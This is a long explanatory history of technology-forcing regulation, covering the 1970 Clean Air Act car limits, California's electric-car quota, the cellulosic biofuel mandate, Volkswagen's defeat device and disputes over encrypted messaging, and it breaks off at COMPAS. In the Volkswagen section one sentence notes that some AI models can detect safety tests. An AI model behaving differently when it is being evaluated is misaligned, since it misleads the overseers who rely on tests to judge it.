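On 31 December 1970, four years after Congress first regulated car safety, the Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut three pollutants in car exhaust by 90%. No car on sale came close to meeting these limits. The deadlines later slipped by five or six years and Congress relaxed one of the three limits, but the companies did build much cleaner cars. The Act became the best-known example of a law that made an industry develop new technology.

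### Why force a technology

A technology-forcing rule is a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet, or that firms would not meet on their own. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define it more narrowly as a regulator mandating a standard that existing technology cannot meet, so that the makers and users of a product bear costs they had been passing on to others. Car exhaust fits this definition well. A driver who pays for a cleaner car breathes almost the same air as before, because nearly all the pollution comes from other people's cars.

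Phil Myers, a professor of mechanical engineering and president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, told his colleagues in 1970 that individual buyers would not pay extra for emission controls even if society needed them. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, contrasts this with a 1969 paper by Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, titled "We've done the job—What's next?" Heinen doubted that exhaust was much of a health problem, since people in Los Angeles lived at least as long as other Americans, and he estimated that further cuts in emissions would cost the country $10 billion.

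A technology-forcing rule can be a performance standard, which sets a measured result, like the crash test for airbags, or a technology standard, often called a design standard, which names the device. Lee and colleagues explain that a performance standard lets a firm look for the cheapest method, including one the regulator has never heard of, while a technology standard can save every firm the search if the regulator already knows the best method. But a firm gains little by inventing something better if the technology standard requires only the best equipment on the market. With either kind, the regulator has to guess how much an industry can invent. A standard that is too strict may produce expensive equipment that does not work, and one that is too lenient does not force firms to develop anything new.

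Before 1970, federal exhaust limits were deliberately modest. A 1965 Act let officials make them only as strict as existing technology allowed, which gave carmakers little reason to look for better technology. The health secretary complained to Congress in 1967 that the state of the art "has tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. Other federal work on air pollution was also slow. *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970* (Greco, 1971) reports that by September 1970 federal officials had not approved any state plan for carrying out the air quality standards that a 1967 law called for.

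Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process Characterizing the Development of the Three-Way*, a study for the Department of Transportation, describes how carmakers responded to a 1963 California law that required exhaust controls on new cars within a year of the state certifying that practical, reasonably priced devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not install any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from chemical firms and their partners. In August the carmakers announced that they would have their own devices ready for the 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said was possible. None of these was a converter, and only Chrysler's was cheaper than the outside firms' devices.

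### The limits and the escape hatch

In 1970 Congress set emission cuts for new cars in law instead of leaving them to an agency. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from 1975 models had to be at least 90% below what the government allowed for 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% from 1971 levels by the 1976 models. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) translated these cuts into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 of carbon monoxide and 0.4 of nitrogen oxides per mile. A car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from the emission-control manufacturers' trade association, notes that lawmakers knew the necessary technology did not yet exist.

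Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy". Congress had allowed for the possibility that the carmakers were right by letting a company ask the EPA to suspend the limits for one year. The agency had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days. It could agree only if a suspension was essential to the public interest, the companies had made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits, the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences had found nothing to the contrary. If the agency agreed, it had to set interim limits as strict as available technology allowed, taking cost into account.

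A company that missed the deadline without a suspension could not legally sell its cars. Few people thought the government would block those sales, because about one American job in seven depended on car production. Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, said during the debate that he expected Congress to act if a shutdown was near.

### How the converters work

Some of the fuel in a petrol engine leaves unburned, as hydrocarbons, and some burns only as far as carbon monoxide. Above about 1,600°C, nitrogen and oxygen from the air also combine in the engine to form nitrogen oxides. Engineers in the 1960s often raised the combustion temperature to burn up hydrocarbons, which produced more nitrogen oxides.

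An oxidation catalyst cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine. The gas flows over pellets or a honeycomb coated with a metal such as platinum. On the metal's surface, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water, without using up the metal. Carmakers usually pumped in extra air to supply the oxygen. The catalyst does not remove nitrogen oxides, so carmakers also fed some exhaust back into the engine to cool the combustion, which reduced power and increased fuel use.

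A three-way catalyst removes nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by making them react with each other. In one such reaction, 2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂, carbon monoxide takes oxygen from nitric oxide, leaving nitrogen and carbon dioxide. But if the exhaust contains spare oxygen, the carbon monoxide reacts with that instead and the nitrogen oxides remain. If it contains too little, some hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide remain. Dexter says that the system works efficiently only at a ratio close to 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. A sensor measures the oxygen in the exhaust, and an electronic control keeps adjusting the fuel supply to hold that ratio as the driver accelerates and slows down. According to Johnson, nobody in the 1970s foresaw that emission and safety rules would lead to the computerised car.

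Both types of converter need unleaded petrol. Refiners added lead to stop engines from knocking, but lead coats the catalyst metal so that the exhaust cannot reach it. In 1957 the carmakers' researchers concluded that oxidation catalysts were the most promising way to control hydrocarbons, but they thought it more practical to develop a catalyst that resisted lead than to remove the lead. In December 1972 the EPA instead issued a rule to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974. Oil companies therefore had to supply unleaded petrol so that carmakers could use converters. Chrysler expected this to add four cents a gallon to the price, while consultants whose study the EPA found more persuasive put the extra production cost at less than a quarter of a cent. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the removal of lead from American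 petrol to these rules for cars with converters.

The converter could not reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and it produces some carbon dioxide itself. In 1970 Myers had called carbon dioxide the car's most abundant pollutant and mentioned the greenhouse effect, but the Act set no limit on it for cars.

### Finding out what was possible

To decide on a suspension, the EPA had to know how far the technology had advanced, which nobody knew. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay emission controls, and the settlement barred them from sharing research on the subject. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this created an information vacuum, and that the EPA filled it through assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975.

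Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) applied for suspensions in spring 1972. The EPA held hearings for over two weeks and issued subpoenas to eight other carmakers and to manufacturers of converters. It obtained results from 500 test cars, only one of which had met the 1975 limits. None had been driven for 50,000 miles. In May the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, turned down all five applications anyway, because he predicted that the companies could succeed in time. His staff used this formula:

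emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The result depended heavily on the deterioration factor. The EPA used 0.80 for Ford's hydrocarbons, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. If a car emits 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor gives 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, well within the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's gives 0.75. GM had done little testing with the best type of converter, so the EPA took a GM car without one and calculated how a converter tested mainly on Fords would have changed its emissions.

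International Harvester and the three big carmakers sued. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges rejected the argument, pressed mainly by GM, that "available" technology had to exist already when a company applied. They said the EPA could make predictions and accept that buyers would have fewer models to choose from. But the companies had produced the only actual test results, and the agency could not override those results without showing that its method of prediction was reliable.

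The judges and George Allen, an EPA official, disagreed about which mistake would be worse. Allen had argued at the hearings that it was safer to refuse a suspension, because the agency could relax the limits later if the technology wasn't ready, but could hardly take back a suspension that proved unnecessary. The judges thought a mistaken refusal would do more harm. The Academy expected one year's delay to cause little extra pollution, because 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon than cars without controls. A late relaxation would also hurt the company that had tried hardest to comply. Ford was ahead of GM, and if GM failed and the EPA then relaxed the limits for everyone, Ford would have spent the money on cars that probably drove worse than its rivals'.

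I think the judges' point about Ford is the more important of the two, because it applies to any rule of this kind.

A company that expects a last-minute reprieve does better to wait than to invest. The court therefore wanted any relief to be early and limited, reasoning that a "limited safety valve permits a more rigorous adherence to an effective regulation".

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the EPA should reconsider, but he did not think judges should evaluate deterioration factors, and he said he did not know enough to do so. He would have required the agency to let the companies challenge its method before it made a decision, so that people who understood the engineering could debate it.

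### A year's delay, with converters for California

The EPA held two more weeks of hearings in March 1973, and this time it showed the companies its proposed method in advance. The technology had improved. Six GM test cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three met the limits at the end. Ruckelshaus's second decision appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). His staff ran a quarter of a million simulated results to estimate, with 95% confidence, the share of its sales each company could be expected to get certified. That share was at least 93% for GM, 55% for Ford, 26% for American Motors and for International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. The industry total of 66% would not meet the basic demand for new cars.

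Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension. His main concern was that factories would have trouble starting to produce about ten million converters a year with no experience of making them in bulk. He said he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from carmakers, but a company that made converter parts had also given it, against its own financial interest. So he set national interim limits that most cars could meet without a converter, and stricter limits for California that would require converters on all new cars. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so each manufacturer would get some practice before equipping the rest.

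Ruckelshaus also had to decide whether the companies had acted in good faith. He had serious doubts about Chrysler, whose case seemed the weakest. Engelhard Industries, whose converters had performed best in Chrysler's own tests, had testified in 1972 that the limits were achievable. Chrysler then gave its contract to a competitor, though it had never tried that company's converter of this type on a car. Engelhard alleged that its testimony had influenced the choice. Ruckelshaus could not establish that, but he found that price had been a dominant influence, with about $5 a car at stake. He still concluded, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had met the requirement, because a finding of bad faith could have closed the company in 1975 and put its employees out of work.

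### Postponement and the three-way catalyst

By 1977, according to Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, companies had missed standards, the government had moved deadlines back, and court disputes had severely hampered enforcement. That year Congress put off the full hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981. It also raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, starting in 1981. The table shows the limits in grams per mile, using figures from the Senate Committee on Public Works and Lee and colleagues.

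| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limit, 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California interim limit, 1975 models | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits under the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| National limit, 1981 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Muskie pointed out in 1973 that, a year before the Act, the industry had agreed at the White House to reach clean-car goals by 1980. The final deadlines ended up close to that date. But interim limits had already halved the permitted emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and most new cars had oxidation catalysts from the 1975 model year.

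Controlling nitrogen oxides took longer. Early in 1975 GM's vice president for environmental affairs called the three-way catalyst "a theoretical possibility". The following year a Volvo fitted with one passed certification tests for California's 1977 limits and met the original federal limits for 1976, including 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides. Volvo and Saab were losing American sales because of high Swedish wages and a strong krona, and Dexter thinks they adopted the system to defend their position with better technology. He also thinks that without foreign competitors, perhaps nobody would have shown that the system was practical to mass-produce, and Congress might have weakened the limits further.

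Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit after a car had met it. The decision may have been reasonable, since all the three-way systems on sale in 1978 were on four-cylinder engines, but most American cars had six or eight cylinders. The catalysts also needed platinum-group metals, whose only significant known reserves were in South Africa and the Soviet Union.

Cost estimates varied with what they covered. In 1973 the Academy expected a 1975 car's emission controls to cost about $160 more than a 1973 car's, including $57 for the catalyst. In 1990 the EPA estimated that the full 90% reduction had cost $746 a car compared with pre-1970 cars. The later figure uses an earlier baseline and includes the three-way catalyst and its electronics, so it does not show that the first estimate was wrong.

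### Counting patents

Lee and colleagues tried to measure whether the rules had made companies more inventive. They searched American patents from 1968 to 1998 by keyword and patent class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant ones, and dated each patent by its application. They found 2,108 patents on emission control and 6,357 on safety. The difference between these totals means little, because the safety search covered a wide range of technologies, including airbags, tyres and theft protection.

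They then modelled the number of patents in a year using a regression suited to counts. In simplified form:

expected patents = exp(a + b × log(compliance cost) + c × all car patents + year effect)

Compliance cost is the estimated cost of the required equipment one or two years earlier, used as a proxy for how demanding the rules were. The total number of car patents controls for changes in how much the industry was inventing overall. The year effects account for other changes from year to year.

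Higher compliance costs were associated with more safety patents, particularly airbag patents, but not with more seat-belt patents. Cost had no significant effect on emissions patents. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the 1980s, when the equipment remained expensive but the government added no new requirements. They rely instead on the year effects, which were high in the 1970s and 1990s, when Congress had tightened the law. These effects rose until 1976 or 1977, fell as the 1980 and 1981 deadlines approached, and peaked again in 1992 or 1993, just before new limits took effect in 1994.

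That timing is consistent with companies inventing before a deadline, but it is weak evidence that the law was the cause. A year effect also includes fuel prices, advances in electronics and anything else that happened that year. The cost measure is flawed too, because equipment costs rise when companies install the equipment, after much of the inventing is over. Patents also vary greatly in value, and many inventions never get one. Most importantly, companies can patent a device without installing it in cars. On the cost measure, the safety rules look more effective than the emissions rules, yet airbags did not become common until about 1990.

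### The same carmakers under two laws

Lee and colleagues describe the two laws as close to an ideal natural experiment. The same companies faced strict new rules from two young federal agencies and fought both sets of rules. The companies put catalysts in most of their 1975 models, but dropped airbags and took more than a decade to bring them back.

Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to how the government implemented the rules, particularly the safety agency's power to postpone its own deadlines. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the EPA and Congress also postponed the emissions deadlines.

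Carmakers had to do more during the emissions delay, however, because the suspension brought stricter interim limits, while postponing passive restraints let companies keep selling cars without them. The burden of proof for emissions fell on the carmaker, which had to show that it could not meet the limits to get more time, whereas the safety agency had to show that its own standards were practicable. And because Congress had written the emissions limits into the Act, the companies could win in court and still gain no more than a year. When they won against the airbag standard, the requirement was suspended until the agency could fix its test dummy.

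Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave take for granted that carmakers could have developed both catalytic converters and airbags in time. They argue that the introduction of a device does not show how complex the technology is, especially when carmakers and suppliers have to develop it together. The two devices did differ technically. Chemical firms had been making catalysts for uses such as mining machinery before they turned to cars. A failed converter leaves the car running normally, while an airbag that goes off at the wrong moment can injure someone. But the patent study uses totals for the whole industry and does not test whether suppliers made the difference.

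The history of each device offers a better test, and it supports Gerard and Lave. California certified converters as practical in 1964, but carmakers avoided them for ten years, until the limits required them. GM ordered sensors for 100,000 airbag systems but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976. It then gave up, and no rule required it or its competitors to continue. The comparison is imperfect because converters improved during those ten years, but in both cases companies had a working device and did not install it widely when the law did not require it.

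The state of the technology explains why some pollutants were cut sooner than others better than enforcement does. Hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides were all covered by the same Act, and the same agency regulated the same companies for all three. Carmakers made large cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide with the 1975 models because the oxidation catalyst was nearly ready. They needed until about 1981 for nitrogen oxides because the three-way catalyst took longer to develop. Enforcement seems to have determined whether companies installed a device once the technology was available.

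### Conditions for success

The comparison suggests six conditions that helped the emissions law work:

1. The law set a measurable result and the EPA had a standard test for it. The safety agency lost years because its test dummy gave inconsistent results. A test can still be cheated, as Volkswagen later showed.
2. A plausible method already existed. Congress asked for something no carmaker was selling, but industry researchers had identified the oxidation catalyst as promising 13 years earlier.
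3. Other companies could profit by proving the carmakers wrong. Engelhard wanted to sell converters, and Volvo wanted to sell cars.
4. The regulator could investigate what was possible. It had subpoenas, test results from competing firms and an independent scientific body to check its conclusions.
5. Companies could get relief, but they had to justify it, and they had to meet interim limits while they waited.
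6. The government could also impose duties on others whose help was needed, in this case the oil companies.

Two laws for one industry cannot show which of these conditions are essential, but they suggest that the original deadline does not have to be realistic and the government does not have to be willing to shut a company down, as long as the company loses something by delaying.

The tight deadline also influenced which technology carmakers chose. Congress had hoped the Act would push them to study new kinds of engine, and Honda had one that met the 1975 limits without a catalyst. Ruckelshaus thought that if the American companies had started work on such engines early in 1971, many of their 1975 cars could probably have met the limits, although he admitted this was hindsight. Two machine-tool manufacturers estimated that converting the industry to a completely new engine would take twelve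 years. With four years to comply, carmakers kept their existing engine and added a converter to the exhaust.

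## Mandates that failed, slipped or were cheated, 1990 to 2026

The catalytic converter let carmakers keep the petrol engine. In 1990 California tried to make them sell some cars without petrol engines, then relaxed or rewrote the requirement four times over the next 13 years. Other mandates went wrong for different reasons. The American government tried to charge refiners for not using a fuel that hardly anybody produced. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met pollution limits only during laboratory tests. European governments have asked for a form of access to encrypted messages that investigators could use but criminals could not. More engineering could have solved only some of these problems, though all of them can look like demands for technology that engineers had not yet delivered.

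### California's electric car quota

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, adopted the zero-emission vehicle quota on 28 September 1990 as a small part of a programme of exhaust limits. The quota required zero-emission vehicles to make up at least 2% of each large carmaker's California sales of cars and light trucks in the 1998 to 2000 model years, 5% in 2001 and 2002, and 10% from 2003. *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) reports that the rule fully applied to seven companies. They could buy credits from each other or pay $5,000 for each car they fell short. CARB would review the rule every two years.

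The idea came from Don Drachand, who ran CARB's vehicle emissions division. He had noticed that cars pollute more as they age, whereas a car without an engine would never get dirtier. His staff had looked at battery cars and found them unpromising, because lead-acid batteries cost too much and stored too little energy. Then in January 1990 GM showed a prototype called the Impact. GM's chairman, Roger Smith, said it could go 124 miles on a charge. Drachand and his colleagues drove it and were very impressed. Smith had also said that owners would have to replace the batteries about every 20,000 miles, for $1,500, but many officials and campaigners later remembered his speech as a promise to sell electric cars by 1996.

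CARB did much less analysis than usual. It estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol car, or $3,500 at most, apparently without counting the home charger. It did not study how many people would accept a short range and long charging times. Andrew Wortman, the one board member with an industry background, warned that owners would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months. He moved to drop the quota, but nobody seconded the motion.

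One industry interviewee complained to Collantes that CARB was "mandating a new technology, and volume, and a schedule". The volume was the real novelty, because a company now had to find buyers for a particular kind of car. Under the exhaust limits of 1970, it could sell whatever cars people wanted, as long as they were clean enough. GM had expected the Impact to reach about 0.5% of its sales, and even the Camaro, its best-selling comparable car in California, had a share below the opening quota of 2%.

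In December 1995 a panel of battery experts told CARB that better batteries were unlikely to be available in the quantities and at the prices the early quotas required. In response, CARB dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 in 1996 but kept the 10% quota for 2003. In 1998 it also began giving partial credit for very clean cars that still produced some emissions, according to CARB's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004).

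In June 2000 a second panel's report, *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000), found that nickel-metal hydride batteries had a realistic chance of lasting ten years and 100,000 miles. But they gave a typical car a range of only 75 to 100 miles, and a pack would cost the carmaker between $9,500 and $13,000 at the volumes needed for 2003. That was $7,000 to $9,000 more than the battery price at which an electric car's lifetime cost would match a petrol car's. The lithium-ion batteries of the time typically lasted only two to four years. The panel thought a cost breakthrough was unlikely for another six to eight years.

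CARB voted unanimously to keep the programme anyway and began offering buyers rebates of up to $9,000. In 2001 it weakened the mandate again, halving the 2003 requirement to 2% of sales, according to WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001). CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) puts the new obligation at between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles. Opponents sued in January 2002, and a federal judge stopped CARB from enforcing the new version. CARB rewrote the rule again in 2003.

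The quota did not meet its own goal, but it kept companies investing in batteries. Leading developers spent an estimated $500 million or more in the time between the two panels, although several gave up because they had lost confidence in the market. By 2000 carmakers had put more than 1,400 electric cars with advanced batteries on the road. Anderman and colleagues had "little doubt" that this work had directly helped the makers of hybrid cars, which need between 5% and 50% of an electric car's battery capacity. The mandate also helped keep GM's EV1 going, because the car's supporters inside GM used the rule to justify further investment. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) suggests that the mandate may have sparked the EV1, but the car grew out of the Impact, which came before the mandate.

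The rest of the 1990 programme did better. It included a very strict exhaust limit that both CARB and the industry doubted petrol cars could meet, which was one reason officials thought they needed electric cars. Honda's 1998 Accord met the limit with an ordinary petrol engine, and the 2000 model met an even stricter one. The success of this performance standard weakened the original case for the electric-car quota, which was about smog. Much of the electric car's later importance came from climate change, which CARB was not trying to address in 1990.

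### A fuel nobody was selling

In 2005 and 2007 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require growing amounts of renewable fuel. Some of it had to be cellulosic biofuel, which is made from fibrous plant material such as maize stalks and wood chips. The Act's cellulosic target for 2012 was equivalent to 500 million gallons of ethanol. If production was going to fall short, a feasibility clause required the EPA to lower the target to the volume it expected to be available.

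The EPA projected 8.65 million gallons for 2012, equivalent to 10.45 million gallons of ethanol, or about 2% of the target. Even this was far too high. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, said the EPA's own records showed no commercial supply that year. Refiners and importers who could not buy the fuel had to buy credits from the government. These would have cost over $8 million for 2012, according to the institute's statement in *API welcomes court decision to end mandate for non-existent biofuels* (Fuel Oil News).

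The institute sued and won in January 2013. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington, which had ruled on the carmakers' request for more time 40 years earlier, threw out the EPA's cellulosic projection. Judge Stephen Williams accepted that Congress wanted to promote the fuel, but not that the EPA could therefore "let the wish be father to the thought" when it predicted how much producers would make. The court upheld the EPA's decision not to reduce the wider target for advanced biofuels, since the agency had explained that other fuels could fill the gap. The EPA later agreed to reconsider its cellulosic standard for 2013 too.

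The EPA had argued that an ambitious requirement would force the technology into the market. Advanced Biofuels USA's *Court Strikes Down Cellulosic Biofuel Mandate* quotes the court's summary of this policy: "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The judges thought refiners could not contribute to the growth of the cellulosic industry. That is slightly overstated, because a large oil company could invest in a cellulosic plant or promise to buy its output. But the refiner would still pay if the plant's engineers failed, while the producers faced no penalty.

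The flaw in the rule's design mattered more than the money, which was trivial for the oil industry. Unlike the emissions rules of the 1970s, the biofuel rule put the duty on companies that mostly could not invent what it required. The EPA also had little reason to forecast cautiously, because it bore none of the cost of an optimistic forecast.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

A computer can easily recognise a laboratory emissions test. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. In its notice of violation to Volkswagen, the EPA said the company's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the software turned the emission controls fully on, but in normal driving it made them less effective.

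On 18 September 2015, the EPA issued a notice about Volkswagen and Audi diesels. It covered about 482,000 four-cylinder cars sold in the United States from the 2009 to 2015 model years, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The EPA later added larger Audis, some of them 2016 models, to its list of affected cars.

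The official test had not detected any of this. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, measured emissions from Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, they found high emissions both in older cars, which trapped nitrogen oxides in the exhaust system, and in newer ones, which used urea to break them down. One bad component was unlikely to have caused the same fault in two different systems. The EPA and CARB demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software.

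These cars met the pollution limit whenever their controls were fully on, but Volkswagen chose to turn the controls down where it did not expect anyone to measure. The Clean Air Act already prohibited such "defeat devices", but regulators had no routine way to find them.

The airbag rule had a milder version of the problem, because a test dummy, unlike a real occupant, never unbuckles its belt. Volkswagen went further and built cars that behaved differently during the emissions test. Fixing every detail of a test in advance makes it repeatable, but it also helps a dishonest company design a product that detects the test. Some AI models can also detect safety tests, even without being programmed to. For cars, regulators had a fairly simple remedy. They could keep the laboratory test and add measurements on the road, in conditions the manufacturer could not predict.

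### Messages only the police can read

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can unscramble it. The company carrying the message does not have the key, so it cannot give the contents to the police even under a court order. Governments have responded by asking for "exceptional access", which would let investigators with legal authority read messages while keeping everybody else out.

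Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists examined this idea in 2015. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, argued that exceptional access conflicts with the way engineers make communications secure:

- Good messaging systems delete keys soon after using them, so that somebody who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Exceptional access requires somebody to keep a way into those messages.
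- An access system adds complexity, and engineers find it hard to foresee how new features will interact with old ones. Many security holes begin this way.
- Whoever stores the access keys becomes an attractive target. A thief who steals them could read the messages of everyone who uses the service.

They also asked which governments would get access. A company that builds such access for Britain would find it hard to refuse China. Neumann, another of the fifteen, recalled in a shorter version of the paper that American law enforcement had made similar demands in the 1990s and warned that it would lose access to evidence. The government dropped the demands, and investigators later found ways to get far more data than before.

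Abelson and colleagues did not prove mathematically that exceptional access is impossible. A company can keep a spare key, but it cannot then truthfully promise that only the user has one. The demand is contradictory only if both access and security must be absolute. If a government would accept a weaker promise, that outsiders will probably not get the key, engineers can work on reducing the risk and politicians can argue about how much risk to accept.

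In one of several replies from officials, two technical experts at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed in 2018 that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a conversation. The encryption would remain intact, with one more person holding a key. But the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, so they could no longer rely on it for the privacy it advertised.

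The British government also compares online access to ordinary searches. A spokesperson told Alexander Martin of The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car and that "the online world is no different". The comparison supports the principle that courts may override privacy, but it does not address the engineers' objection, because police can search one house without weakening the locks on all the others.

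### British and European law in 2026

Apple's Advanced Data Protection stores the keys to a customer's iCloud backups and files on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read them. Britain gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to be able to help investigators. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users in February 2025, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). It did not find a way to both keep the encryption and comply with the notice.

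For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the use of surveillance powers, confirmed that it did. Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) reports that the judges rejected the claim that confirmation would damage national security. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027. Court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* indicated that the notice would cover iCloud customers anywhere in the world. But customers outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). In August 2026 the campaign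 group Liberty (2026) said Apple had brought a second complaint, against the Home Secretary's powers to issue such notices.

Another British law, the Online Safety Act 2023, lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require services to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material. While Parliament was debating the bill, a minister said Ofcom could require this only where it was technically feasible. This postponed the dispute over encrypted messages until somebody invented a suitable tool, and Parliament did not have to say how much privacy it would give up.

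The European Union has been negotiating a law on the same material since 2022, when the European Commission proposed rules that could have required companies to scan encrypted messages. An interim law, valid until 3 April 2028, lets companies scan voluntarily but explicitly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. Google, Meta and Microsoft are among those that do scan. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the permanent law too.

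That agreement now looks less secure. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a document leaked on 1 December 2026. In it, Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning, in which software checks content on the user's device before encrypting it. The European Parliament wants mandatory searches aimed at suspects instead of voluntary scanning of everybody. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account, reports that nearly 600 scientists published an open letter against indiscriminate scanning on 1 December. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December.

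Client-side scanning is the most serious attempt to get around the conflict. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, says that tools for matching known images are effective and preserve privacy. A group of security researchers had already argued in 2021 that scanning on everyone's device amounts to bulk interception. The charity's case is stronger for known images than for new images or grooming, which software has to classify without a list to match against. But even perfect matching requires software to inspect messages on behalf of someone other than the sender and recipient. Encryption still protects the message in transit, but the user has lost part of the privacy it was supposed to provide.

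### Four meanings of "it can't be done"

A company that says it cannot meet a requirement may mean that the technology is not ready, as with electric car batteries in 1995 and cellulosic fuel in 2012. More time can help if those bound by the requirement can do the work and have interim targets to meet. CARB gave carmakers more time in 1996, but it removed five years of quotas at once and so gave up most of its pressure on them.

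The technology may instead work but cost too much. By 2000 cost was a large part of the trouble with electric cars, although range was still a problem. Engineers could tell CARB how big the cost gap was, but not whether buyers, carmakers or taxpayers should cover it. The state's rebate of up to $9,000 happened to match the top of the panel's estimate of the extra battery cost. CARB was deciding who should pay, a question it could have considered more carefully in 1990.

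If a company can cheat the test, passing it is weak evidence that the company has met the requirement, and relaxing the limit would only reward the cheating. The regulator needs better measurements and enough staff to make them. It also needs outsiders who are free to check, since university researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating after the official test missed it.

If two requirements contradict each other, no amount of time or money will produce a system that meets both. One way to find out whether they do is to ask for an actual design and see what is lost. With encryption, GCHQ's proposal would have misled users about who was in a conversation, client-side scanning makes the device less private, and a spare key ends the user's exclusive control. Engineers can explain these losses, but a legislature should choose between them in public. In Britain, Apple's customers lost the stronger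 protection while their government refused to admit that it had asked for anything.

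## How fairness and alignment became engineering problems, 2014 to 2024

Governments wanted encrypted messages to be private but also open to investigators, and engineers showed that these aims conflict. Similarly, researchers proved in 2016 that software usually cannot satisfy two sensible measures of fairness between racial groups at the same time. The proof was possible because computer scientists had started to define fairness as something they could calculate. Around the same time, other researchers were looking for workable definitions of a different worry, that very capable AI might act against people's wishes. Both efforts produced new knowledge but left open who should choose the definitions.

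### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whether to release people before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, now called Equivant, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

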